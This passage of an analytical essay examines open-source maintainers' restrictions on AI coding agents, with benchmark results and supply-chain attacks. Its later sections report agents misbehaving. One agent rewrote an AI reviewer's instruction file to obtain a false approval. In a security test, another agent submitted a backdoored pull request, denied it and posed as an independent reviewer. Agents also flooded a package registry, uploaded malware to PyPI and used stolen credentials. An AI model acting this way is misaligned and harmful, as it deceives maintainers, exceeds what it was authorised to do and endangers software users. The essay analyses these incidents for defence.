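An agent that can't reach a library's current documentation may rely on what it learned about an older version. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 270 functions that popular Python libraries had added, changed or replaced after the models' training. When the models were given only a short description of each change, about a quarter of the programs they wrote did not use it. Of the rest, 42.55 per cent ran, compared with 66.36 per cent when the models had the full documentation. The 11 models included old ones such as GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama. All 11 answered without running their code, whereas an agent can run its code, read the error and try again.

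Vercel tested agents on features of Next.js 16 that were missing from the models' training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* gives these results:

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation it could open when it chose | 53% |
| The same documentation and an instruction to open it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in a file that agents always read | 100% |

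When the agents could choose whether to open the documentation, they didn't open it in 56 per cent of cases, and making it available achieved nothing by itself. Vercel picked tasks that depend on new features, so most everyday work would probably gain less than 47 points.

Newer agents need this help much less. The project's own scoreboard, Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, showed the following in November 2026:

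| Agent's model | Tested | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | April | 36% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 57% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Current | 82% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | Current | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Current | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Current | 100% | 100% |

Documentation raises the average pass rate across all 16 current agents from about 91 to 98 per cent. A task counts as passed if any of four attempts succeeds. The April scores may be too low, because Next.js counts tasks it added later as failures for agents that never tried them. The last column adds the tasks that an agent passed only with documentation, so it can't show whether documentation made any tasks harder.

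The perfect scores don't prove that the best agents can do without documentation. Their models may have been trained on the Next.js 16 documentation, which the project published openly. If AI developers couldn't collect a library's documentation, an agent using that library might still perform like the agents that Vercel tested.

Next.js also makes its documentation easy for agents to find. According to Next.js' *Next 16.3 AI improvements*, the package has included a copy since version 16.2, and version 16.3 automatically points agents to it. An agent can read that copy even if a crawler defence blocks it from the website. Tailwind's founder, by contrast, turned down a proposal to publish documentation in a format for AI models.

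### Reading the code instead

Without documentation, an agent can still read the library's code on the user's machine. Many tend to do this even when documentation is available. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 203 real upgrades in which a new version of a library had broken the software that used it. The agents could look up documentation but not the original fix. The table covers four agent programs, all running GPT-5.5.

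| Program | Attempts that consulted documentation | Attempts that inspected the library itself | Upgrades solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI | 18 | 151 | 100 |
| Codex | 97 | 172 | 99 |
| OpenCode | 72 | 155 | 81 |
| Claude Code | 47 | 178 | 70 |

Copilot CLI consulted documentation far less often than Codex and solved one more upgrade, so agents can evidently solve many upgrades without it. This doesn't show that documentation is useless, because the two programs differ in other ways.

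The agents also failed at least half the time. In one case, a database called ArcadeDB was moving to a new version of a query engine. In the old version, adding one to the largest signed 64-bit integer produced a negative number, but in the new version it causes an error. Two of the agents rewrote ArcadeDB's code to keep the old behaviour and failed the tests. They could have learned what had changed from the engine's code, but its upgrade guide also explains the change and makes clear that it was deliberate.

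Luo and colleagues then told agents to read the migration documentation or the installed code, search the whole project for affected code, and test the result. Copilot CLI's total rose from 100 to 115 and Codex's from 99 to 105. Because the instructions covered more than documentation, the gain may have little to do with it. The most common failure was an incomplete upgrade, in which the agent changed only some of the affected code.

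A library can also be useful without making an agent's program more likely to work. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 242 programming problems and no internet access. The agents passed 86.4 per cent of tests without a library, about as many as with one. A library mainly made their programs simpler. Even with an established library, their programs scored 61.5 out of 100 for simplicity against an expert's, which corresponds to roughly 1.6 times the size and complexity, partly because agents rewrote features the library already had. If agents lose access to good explanations of a library, users may get longer programs that still pass their tests. However, the researchers chose problems that agents could solve without a library, so the results don't apply to software that nobody could reasonably rewrite.

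Packaged documentation may also save agents time compared with reading code. Tessl's *Proposed evaluation framework for coding agents* reports that agents with such documentation were about 35 per cent better at using libraries as intended, and finished sooner than agents with direct access to the source code. Tessl sells the documentation, so these results need an independent test.

### Instructions for agents

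Over 60,000 public repositories contain instructions for agents, usually in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that agents read at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help. Four agents were run on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects, with the developers' own file, with an AI-generated one, and with no file.

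The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average and the generated ones lowered it by 2 per cent, but either difference could be due to chance. Generated files also made tasks 23 per cent more expensive, because agents ran more tests and read more of the project. The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and they almost never used it otherwise. But descriptions of how the project was organised didn't help them find the right code any sooner.

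*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 288 attempts at 17 tasks. With a context file, Claude Code's success rate rose from 53.3 to 55.6 per cent, while Codex's fell from 58.8 to 56.9 per cent. The experiment was so small that it would have missed a 30-point improvement almost half the time. Khatri's more informative finding came from reading the near misses, in which the agents had usually made a programming mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented.

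One project's file did save time. It included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code then ran the full suite less often and finished nearly a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain.

These results fit with Vercel's if instructions help mainly when they contain something the agent doesn't know and can't easily find out, such as a function added last month or a warning about slow tests. A description of the folders would add little, because an agent can list them itself.

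Instructions can also become outdated. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) used 732 attempts at small bug fixes to study three outdated lines in real projects' instruction files. The developers of one project, pyflow, had moved some tests to another folder but left the old location in the instructions. Agents used the old command in 78 of 80 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more steps per attempt than with a correct line, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 attempts, its first check of the fix ran no tests, although the computer reported success. The agents still fixed nearly every bug, but none corrected the file, so the next agent would waste the same steps.

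Maintainers who refuse to write these files therefore probably make little difference to how agents perform on ordinary tasks. The files may restrict agents more effectively than they help them, since agents follow what they read. llama.cpp's instruction to leave the project alone relies on this, though an agent's operator can tell the agent to do otherwise.

### Fixes that stay in private copies

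When a project won't accept a fix, the person who needs it can keep it in a private copy. Suppose a company uses a library for its login page:

1. In January, the company's agent fixes a bug in its copy of the library. The project takes no outside code, so the official version keeps the bug.
2. In March, the project reorganises its login code. The company's fix no longer fits, and the company stays on the January version.
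3. In June, the project publishes a security fix for the reorganised code. Somebody has to adapt it to the company's copy, if anybody notices that the copy needs it.
4. The company's agent reads the library's current documentation, which now describes code that the copy doesn't have.

Agents working for other companies install the official version and run into the January bug again, so if 50 companies need the fix, their agents may write it 50 times.

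Missed security fixes are common in copied code. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examined 153 pairs of original projects and forks (copies that people develop separately) in which a security-related change seemed to be missing, and manually confirmed 83 potential vulnerabilities that were already public. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) looked at files that contained known flaws when developers copied them into other projects. It could confirm the exact official fix in 44 per cent of copied libraries and 71 per cent of forks that take updates from the original. Where it could observe a repair, the median delay was 640 days.

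Those figures include some harmless cases. *Did You Forkget It?* (2025) quotes the maintainer of a copy of the Linux kernel for ARM processors, who pointed out that flaws in code for x86 processors don't affect that copy. The studies also cover copies that people made for many reasons, so they can't show how many were made because a project rejected AI-written work.

Godot's ban has led to at least one such copy, kept by de Icaza's team. If each new Godot release conflicted with 5 per cent of the copy's roughly 70 improvements, the team would have to resolve three or four conflicts each time. An agent that handles these conflicts well, as de Icaza's seem to, could prevent much of the drift. An agent's ability to finish upgrades matters because merging a new release into a changed copy is similar work.

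A project can also refuse a patch and still fix the bug. tldraw and Ladybird, for example, can fix a bug for everyone once somebody reports it. A private copy is more likely when maintainers don't want the change or have no time for the report.

### What maintainers notice that tests miss

Automated tests can check whether a patch fixes a bug, while maintainers also judge whether they want to maintain the code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the difference. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

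Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches to review that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, and METR treated that as a perfect score. For example, if maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 per cent.

On this scale, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass. It sorted their main reasons into three groups:

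- poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignores the project's standards
- damage to other parts of the project
- failure to solve the reported problem.

The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all of which are now old. Most of the improvement between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than Anthropic's models. The scores maintainers gave rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks and becomes very uncertain when METR counts only the leading model of each period.

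Some of the conditions made the agents look worse than they would in practice, because the agents had only one attempt and couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Other conditions helped the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the changes were small, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions. METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) had used much larger tasks, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38 per cent of the time.

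Tests can miss even a large failure. In *Building to the Test*, a 2026 study of what coding agents deliver, an agent had to build a table component for websites and a demonstration page that used it. The page had its own code for resizing columns and never called the component's. When the researchers disabled the component's resizing function, the same 29 tests still passed. A maintainer who used the component elsewhere would have relied on resizing code that no test had exercised.

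Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers often write a test for one specific change, so it may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they considered a patch valid for only one of those issues.

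Maintainers' objections improve a patch only if they reach someone who can revise it. When a project closes patches without reading them, the sender may keep using a faulty one because it passed the tests. By METR's estimate, maintainers would have objected to about half of the older models' patches that passed. METR did not compare projects that review outside contributions with projects that have stopped. AI reviewers like de Icaza's might catch some of the same faults.

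### Progress during the backlash

Agents have improved while more maintainers have restricted them. *AI Agent Evaluations*, a scoreboard from Nuxt, another open source web framework, showed in December 2026 that eight of 11 current agents could complete at least 97 per cent of its tasks. Most of those eight succeeded on the first attempt at least 94 per cent of the time. Any harm from the backlash has been too small to stop this progress.

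The backlash could still have slowed agents' progress, or affected projects that nobody tests. Nuxt and Next.js both publish test results for agents, and Next.js also supplies them with documentation. Good scores on those tests are weak evidence of how agents would perform on a project that blocks automated visitors and closes outside patches. A fairer test would use libraries released after a model's training and give the same agent the same tasks twice, once with access to the project's website and discussions and once without. To measure the value of review, researchers would also have to follow the patches for months, because the faults maintainers worry about often appear only when somebody changes the code again.

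## Whether less cooperation weakens the software supply chain

An agent can often work around missing documentation, but it has little protection against a package that an attacker has tampered with. A supply-chain attack reaches users through a package, tool or update they already trust, and AI developers trust many of these. Documenso cited such attacks as its reason for turning away most outside pull requests. How much this policy helps depends on how attackers tamper with the software.

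### Forty minutes of LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open source Python library that lets a program use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies through a single interface. Some developers install it unknowingly because the AI frameworks DSPy and CrewAI depend on it (*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked*, 2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. These versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

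The attackers uploaded their versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, probably through a maintainer's account, without changing the project's public code, so reviewers had no chance to spot them. The developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's CI ran. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image weren't affected, because it "pins" its dependencies, so it always installs the same chosen versions.

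Somebody who built an agent with CrewAI therefore relied on LiteLLM, and through it on a scanner they may never have heard of. Let *n* be the number of packages a program relies on, and *r* the chance that attackers compromise any one of them in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that they compromise at least one is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

If *r* is one in 10,000, a program with 100 dependencies has about a 1 per cent chance, and one with 1,000 has about a 9.5 per cent chance. Pinning lowers the chance that a bad version gets installed, but it also delays security fixes until somebody updates the pinned version.

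### The co-maintainer of xz

In the best-known attack on a tired maintainer, the attacker gained access without stealing a password. Lasse Collin had maintained xz, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, largely alone for years. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year, several accounts that probably belonged to the same operation complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems had limited his work on it. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and began publishing releases.

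In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a hidden backdoor that could have let its owner control many Linux servers. Part of the malicious code was only in the release files, so people who read the public repository couldn't see all of it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer, traced the delay to xz, and published a warning on 29 March. By then the release had been out for about five weeks and had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few systems in everyday use.

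A ban on AI-written patches wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan. A policy like Zig's of investing in people who stay wouldn't have either, because Jia Tan stayed for more than two years and did real work. Refusing all outside code would have kept Jia Tan out, but it would also have left Collin without help.

### Stolen accounts

Attackers can also take over the account of somebody a project already trusts. Shai-Hulud, a worm that hit npm in September 2025, did this automatically, without anyone having to approve a stranger's patch. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and keys. If it found the developer's npm credentials, it used them to publish infected versions of their other packages, which then infected more developers. The first wave compromised more than 500 packages, and a new version appeared in November.

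A variant reached OpenAI in May 2026 through TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware affected two employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update its apps. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or altered its software.

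OpenAI had replaced its Mac certificate only weeks earlier because of an attack on axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests. On 31 March an attacker used a maintainer's npm account to publish malicious versions of the library. Wright reports in *Axios NPM Supply Chain Compromise* that axios is downloaded over 100 million times a week, and Datadog Security Labs counts 174,000 npm packages that depend on it. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group, according to The Hacker News (2026).

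The automated process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps, including ChatGPT and Codex, made one of those downloads. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says the attacker probably failed to steal the signing certificate, but the company treated it as stolen anyway. Someone with the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine.

The axios project's previous release came from an automated process tied to the public repository, which is safer than uploading a package directly. But the hijacked account could still upload directly. A secure release process therefore does little to protect a project if one stolen account can bypass it.

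OpenAI blames its own settings for the axios incident. The process didn't pin an exact version of one of its tools, and it accepted new packages immediately. The malicious axios releases lasted about three hours and LiteLLM's about 40 minutes, so a rule to wait a day before installing anything new would have avoided both. OpenAI was introducing such a rule when the TanStack attack happened, but the two affected devices didn't have it yet. The rule delays urgent fixes by a day unless somebody makes an exception. It also works only if other people find the problem during the wait, and a day would not have been long enough for xz.

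### Agents that attack repositories

AI agents have also attacked open source projects through pull requests. Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw targeted at least seven repositories, including projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. It described itself as an autonomous agent running Claude Opus 4.5. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, explains that the account looked for projects whose CI ran strangers' code with the project's own permissions. It then opened pull requests that made CI run such code, so it didn't need a maintainer to merge anything.

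Reports differ on how many of its seven targets the bot compromised. Sharma's post gives both "at least 4" and "at least 6", while InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) gives five. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells protection against such attacks, but the post links to public logs for its main claims.

At one project, the agent tried to make an AI reviewer change the project and post a false approval by rewriting the reviewer's instruction file. The reviewer, which ran on Claude, recognised the attack and advised the maintainers not to merge. Even if the reviewer had followed the instructions, the attack would probably have failed because the reviewer had no permission to edit files. Datadog also uses AI to screen pull requests. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper write that the company gets nearly 10,000 a week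 from inside and outside, too many to check by hand for malicious code.

Trivy suffered the worst damage. The agent stole a credential that somebody then used to take over the repository and delete years of releases. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security (2026), acknowledged that it hadn't fully contained the breach and that attackers had reused their access to distribute malicious versions. The UAE Cyber Security Council also traces those versions to credentials left exposed after the breach disclosed on 1 March. If LiteLLM's developers are right about Trivy's role, an AI agent's pull request in February helped attackers steal from AI developers in March, though different people may have carried out each stage.

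The attack on Trivy is good evidence for restricting pull requests from strangers. If Trivy had accepted them only from collaborators, the agent couldn't have used this route. GitHub's cap on open pull requests wouldn't have helped, because the agent needed only one. But Trivy could also have blocked the attack by running outsiders' code without access to its credentials, which would have kept the project open to everyone else.

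### A false reviewer

In July 2026, an agent tried to persuade people to accept malicious code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated company network. The agent had access to the real internet and mistook an unrelated open source project for part of the exercise. AISI found that it had sent the project a malicious pull request.

The agent included a working bug fix as cover, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer closed the pull request, and AISI found no evidence of harm. The attempt took 34 hours, whereas the people behind Jia Tan spent more than two years winning Collin's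 trust.

AISI had switched off safeguards that normally accompany the model, so the agent wasn't the same as the one ordinary Claude users would have had. Still, the case shows that a supportive comment from an unfamiliar account is worth very little. A system like Vouch is harder to fool because it doesn't count endorsements from strangers.

The case also shows what outsiders can contribute, since the person who raised the alarm was not the maintainer. That person might not have been reading the project if all its work had been done in private. But a project that took no outside pull requests wouldn't have needed the warning.

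### Attacks on the registries

Some agents have gone directly to the package registries, where a project's contribution rules don't apply. In May 2026, new accounts flooded RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby programming language, with junk packages. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* counted more than 500 at the time. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for several days, which also shut out honest newcomers.

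Four months later, researchers at the nonprofit Nightingale Collective traced the flood to OpenAI's agents. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, reports that the agents had used thousands of packages, mostly to collect public documents from British local government websites. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet but said their tasks were benign.

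The agents had also tried to steal users' keys through a previously unknown flaw. RubyGems patched it more than two months later, and it isn't clear whether any of the attempts worked (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*). According to the researchers, OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems that it was responsible. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, the company behind transformers, which reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events (Hugging Face, 2026, *Security incident disclosure*). AI developers are therefore adding to the work of the people who maintain the software they depend on.

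### Packages that models invent

Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker takes advantage of this mistake:

1. The attacker asks models for code and notes any package names they make up.
2. The attacker registers one of the names and uploads a malicious package.
3. A model later makes up the same name for somebody else, and that person or their agent installs the package.

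The usually quoted rates at which models invent package names come from 2024 models that wrote code without looking anything up. They are a poor guide to current agents, which can search a registry and see an error when an installation fails. But these checks work best before an attacker registers the invented name. After that, the search finds a package and the installation succeeds.

An attacker can exploit invented package names even if agents very rarely use them. If agents installed packages 100 million times a month, one installation in a million used an invented name, and a tenth of those used the same name, whoever registered that name would get ten victims a month with very little work. These figures are hypothetical, but the number of victims depends on the total number of installations as much as on the error rate.

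An incident at Anthropic shows how quickly such a package can spread. In a security test, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's setup instructions, which mentioned a Python package that didn't exist. It registered the name on the real PyPI, which it had concluded was part of the simulation, and uploaded malware. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

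This wasn't quite slopsquatting, because the name came from the test's instructions rather than a model's mistake. Also, at least one of the 15 systems was a scanner that would have installed a package with any name. Refusing strangers' pull requests does nothing about this kind of attack. Blocking agents from documentation could make it slightly more likely, because an agent that can't read the official installation command may have to guess it.

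### What closing to outsiders would have prevented

The attacks on individual projects took three main routes: earned trust, stolen accounts and code that ran before anyone reviewed it.

| Attack | How the attacker got in | Would refusing strangers' pull requests have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| xz, 2024 | Became a co-maintainer after years of useful work | Yes, but Collin would have had no help |
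| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | Used developers' stolen credentials | No |
| Trivy, February 2026 | Opened a pull request that CI ran automatically | Yes, but safer CI settings would have too |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Published directly, probably with stolen credentials | Not at LiteLLM itself |
| axios, March 2026 | Hijacked a maintainer's account | No |

These are well-known cases, so they don't show how common each route is. A project that refuses outside code also can't know how many malicious patches it would have received. But the attacks that reached OpenAI and LiteLLM's users came through packages and tools they already trusted, and better publishing controls would have protected them more than stricter rules for contributors.

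Restrictions can still improve security indirectly. A maintainer who spends less time on poor patches has more time for accurate vulnerability reports, which have also become a heavy load. Projects that refuse outside code can still accept these reports.

### Jazzband

The strongest evidence that openness itself can be a risk comes from Jazzband, a group that maintained Python projects together. Every member could change the code and merge pull requests. Over ten years, it grew to 3,135 members and maintained 84 projects. Software that passed through it gets more than 150 million downloads a month.

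Jannis Leidel, the founder of Jazzband, announced on 14 March 2026 that it would close. Jazzband (2026) explains that the flood of AI-generated pull requests and issues had made it unsafe to let every new member merge changes. Jazzband had assumed that the worst a member might do was merge the wrong change by accident.

AI wasn't the only cause of Jazzband's closure. Leidel handled every project transfer and change to publishing rights, and had tried several times to share the work without lasting success. As early as 2017, people had asked whether this arrangement could continue. Jazzband's release system also couldn't support the more secure publishing method that axios used. The group might have closed eventually without AI, but spam made its most unusual feature, open access, much harder to defend.

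Under its *Wind-Down Plan* (2026), Jazzband will transfer its projects between June and December 2026 and archive any without an active lead or a willing recipient. Some projects built on Django have gone to Django Commons, a similar group with five administrators. Leidel knew of no equivalent for other Python projects, such as pip-tools, which has 23 million downloads a month. These projects can move to a lead's personal account, but that may leave them dependent on one person again.

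### How many maintainers are enough

Adding maintainers protects a project if one leaves, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal. In the next table, each maintainer has a 10 per cent chance of leaving and a 0.5 per cent chance of losing control of their account in a given year. Both figures are invented, and the calculation treats each person's risks as independent.

| Maintainers who can publish | Chance that all of them leave | Chance that attackers take over at least one account |
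|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.5% |

Going from one maintainer to two cuts the risk of abandonment by 90% and adds half a percentage point to the risk of a takeover. A fifth maintainer adds about as much takeover risk as the second did, but hardly reduces the risk of abandonment. At the same rate, Jazzband's 3,135 members would have lost control of about 16 accounts a year. A takeover can also harm users within minutes, while an abandoned package usually becomes dangerous more slowly, so a project might reasonably stop at two or three maintainers.

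Most projects have a single maintainer, which is the opposite of Jazzband's problem. If that person disappears, whoever takes over the package also inherits its users' trust, which is what the people behind Jia Tan wanted.

This makes the supply of newcomers a security concern, because maintainers who refuse outside patches have less evidence of whom they can trust. Ladybird can still draw on its past contributors, but a small project could lack a trusted successor as soon as its maintainer wants to stop. tldraw and Ladybird both changed their policies in 2026, so it is too early to compare how quickly projects fix flaws with and without outside patches.

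Projects can let newcomers prove themselves without giving them the power to publish, as Django does with its reviewers. A project could also build each release automatically from the public code and require two maintainers to approve it. These measures would have made the xz backdoor harder to hide, and if the registry enforced them, an attacker who stole one maintainer's account couldn't publish a release with it. But they require at least two active maintainers, which many projects don't have.

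### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places most of the legal responsibility on companies that sell software and connected devices, which it calls manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. They must also report severe security incidents.

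Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to check the components they use, including open source ones, and handle vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Who | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| A company that sells a product containing open source | All the manufacturer's duties, including for the open source parts |
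| An organisation that gives sustained support to open source meant for commercial use, such as a foundation (a "steward") | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some reporting, with no fines |
| A volunteer who publishes software without a commercial purpose | Nothing |
| Someone who contributes to a project they aren't responsible for | Nothing |

The Act covers software that people install, such as OpenAI's desktop apps, but generally not a service they use only through a website. An AI company that sells an app in the EU can't pass its duties to the volunteer who wrote a library the app uses. It may still need that volunteer's help, because someone who knows the code can often find and fix a flaw much faster. Maintainers with no duties under the Act could therefore get more urgent requests from companies that must meet its deadlines.

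The Act will also require manufacturers to report any vulnerability they find in a component to its maintainers, and to share the fix if they have written one. Maintainers don't have to accept the fix. If an AI company's agent writes it and the project refuses AI-written code, the company can still meet its obligation by sending the patch, and the maintainers can use the report to write their own. Other users of the component would then have to wait for the maintainers' version, unless the company publishes its patch separately.
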